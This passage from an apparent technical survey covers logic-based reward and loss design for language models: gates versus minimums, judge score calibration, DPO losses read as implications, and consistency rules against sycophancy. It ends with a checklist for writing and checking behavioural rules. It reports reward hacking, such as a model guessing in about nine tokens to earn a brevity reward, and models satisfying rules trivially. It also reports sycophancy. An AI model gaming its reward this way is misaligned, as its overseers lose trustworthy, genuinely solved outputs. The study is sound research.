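With the average, the model stopped working out the problems and guessed in about nine tokens. The minimum led to the same behaviour, although it gives no reward for a wrong answer. At the start, only 0.3% of replies were both correct and brief, so a group of eight would contain a rewarded reply about 2% of the time. A long correct solution scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the minimum did not reward the model for learning to solve problems before it learned to shorten its solutions.

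The gate produced more replies that were both correct and brief than the minimum did, even though the minimum rewarded that combination. So the minimum failed because training could not find good solutions. The gate's formula is correct·(1 + brief)/2, which is the average of "correct" and "correct and brief". A long correct reply scores 0.5, a short correct one 1, and a wrong one 0.

Every t-norm is commutative, so none can give correctness priority over brevity. Priority requires an asymmetric formula, and unequal weights don't provide it reliably. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity protected correctness in the larger model's negative-answer test, but in the same test with Qwen3-1.7B, the solved rate fell to 4.0%, compared with 48.1% for correctness alone. Standardising the scores within each group contributes to this drop. If no reply in a group is correct and only one is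 brief, that reply scores 0.1 and the rest score zero, so standardising gives it the same advantage as it would have with a brevity weight of 1.

These results are consistent with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The "and" groups in that paper worked reasonably well because the reward summed several of them, so a reply could earn credit for completing just one. The minimum in the mathematics test gave no partial credit.

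### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge may answer "Yes" or "No" much more decisively for some conditions than for others. If meeting one condition typically raises the log-probability difference between "Yes" and "No" by 30, and meeting another raises it by 5, the first has six times the influence in an equally weighted sum.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by using the true labels to rescale every condition to the same average gap, but that made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one data set, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnified the random errors of conditions that the judge could barely distinguish. Limiting extreme scores worked better, with 77.2% of groups in the right order, while adding probabilities gave 74.6%. Counting yes-or-no verdicts gave 31.4%, partly because a tie between unequal replies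 counted as an error.

Limiting extreme scores also worked best for training a model on writing tasks, although here probabilities did better than raw differences. The model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw differences, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with limited differences. But these experiments defined the better reply as the one that met more conditions, so meeting one condition could make up for failing another. The experiments therefore can't show whether an "and" would be better for a rule in which safety is essential.

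*MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies a related bias in GRPO towards whichever reward varies most within a group. It standardises each reward separately before adding them, and reports that this consistently avoided reward hacking on its own tasks. But when Li, Woo and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved fell to 21.7% in the brevity test and 2.1% in the negative-answer test. Standardising gives the two rewards equal influence, which doesn't help if one of them should take priority.

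### Losses that differentiate through a formula

Some methods apply logic directly to a language model's probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) fine-tuned language models with a loss based on a limited set of facts and rules. They report that the models became more consistent than earlier baselines and that the improvement extended to similar facts not seen in training. An earlier version, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), turns implications into a semantic loss and reports better results than methods that use external solvers.

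Including the facts in the formula matters because a model can satisfy an implication by giving its antecedent a low probability. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.2 to "a sparrow has wings". Under independence, "if a sparrow is a bird, it has wings" has probability 0.28. Lowering the probability of "a sparrow is a bird" to 0.1 raises this to 0.92. If the formula also includes the fact that a sparrow is a bird, the same change lowers the formula's probability from 0.18 to 0.02.

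The same weakness appears in preference training, which uses pairs of replies where people preferred one (the winner) to the other (the loser). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates DPO and related losses into formulas. Many of these losses share the core rule "if the model accepts the loser, it accepts the winner", but differ in which combinations of true and false they count.

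The table shows what happens to three of these formulas if the winner's probability stays at 0.2 and the loser's falls from 0.4 to 0.01.

| Formula | Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| If loser, then winner | unCPO | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| The same, given that the model accepts exactly one | ORPO | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Winner and not loser | Cross-entropy with an unlikelihood term | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A model can almost fully satisfy the first two without becoming any more likely to write the winning reply. With the "and" in the last row, most of the loss still remains. The implication again uses the Reichenbach formula, which at the starting values pushes the losing reply down with a strength of 0.8 and the winning reply up with a strength of 0.4.

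DPO uses four probabilities, for the winner and the loser under both the trained model and a frozen reference model. Treating each as a true-or-false prediction gives 16 combinations, and a loss can count each combination for the winner, the loser, both or neither. That makes 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible losses. Richardson and colleagues tested only a few new ones in a small case study.

Product gradients can also disrupt training inside a language model. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) replaced part of each feed-forward layer in a 125-million-parameter model with products of truth degrees, and the model predicted text as well as an ordinary one. But when the products made up the whole layer, training broke down within about 16,000 steps, apparently because of poor gradients when the inputs were close to 0 or 1. This experiment did not involve rules about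 behaviour. Direct comparisons of Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz as training losses have used only small classifiers, mostly of images, so their rankings may not hold for a chatbot.

### Rules that relate several answers

Some rules can only be checked by comparing replies. A model is sycophantic, for example, if its answer to the same question changes to match the user's stated opinion. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training on such rules directly. They write each rule as an implication from a relation between prompts to a relation between answers. For sycophancy, if two prompts differ only in the user's opinion, the answers should mean the same thing. A consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1.

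This antecedent concerns the prompts, not the model's output, so training can't falsify it. But a model could still satisfy the rule by giving the same answer to every question, so Pres and colleagues combine the rule with an ordinary loss. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

The proposal compares answers that the model samples separately, so it also penalises uncertainty. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.7 whatever the user's opinion. Two sampled answers then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, even though the opinion has no effect. Training can raise this to 1 by making the model certain, even when uncertainty is appropriate. A Łukasiewicz "if and only if" applied to the two probabilities gives 1 − |0.7 − 0.7| = 1, so it would penalise only the effect of the opinion.

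Another of their rules requires contradictory statements to get contradictory answers. This works if one statement is known to be true, as in their example about a Japanese emperor. It is too strict as a general rule, because two statements can contradict each other and both be false. For example, "the car is red" and "the car is blue" are both false if the car is green.

### Writing and checking a behavioural rule

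1. List every combination of true and false for the predicates, and mark the ones the rule should allow. Three predicates have eight combinations. Compare this list with the combinations the formula allows. Bortolotti and colleagues call a formula strict if it only excludes valid combinations, permissive if it only admits invalid ones, and incomparable if it does both.

2. Test the judge on each predicate separately, using replies that people have labelled. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies and found that average accuracy ranged from 44% with their smallest grader to 94% with their largest.

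3. Decide which conditions may offset each other. Use a sum for those that may, an "and" for those that must hold together, and a gate for one that takes priority.

4. Calculate the formula's score for a few invented replies, such as A to D, and check that the right one wins. For reinforcement learning, also calculate the advantages and count how many real groups have identical scores. If many do, give partial credit for the most important condition.

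5. Edit some real replies and score them again. Removing essential advice should lower the score clearly, while adding an irrelevant detail should not raise it. Paraphrase some replies as well, to see how much the score varies by chance.

6. During training, track each predicate separately and have people or a different judge assess replies against criteria that are not in the reward. For an "if-then" rule, also track how often the antecedent is true.

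7. If the same rule will serve as a monitor, set its alarm threshold separately on replies known to be acceptable.
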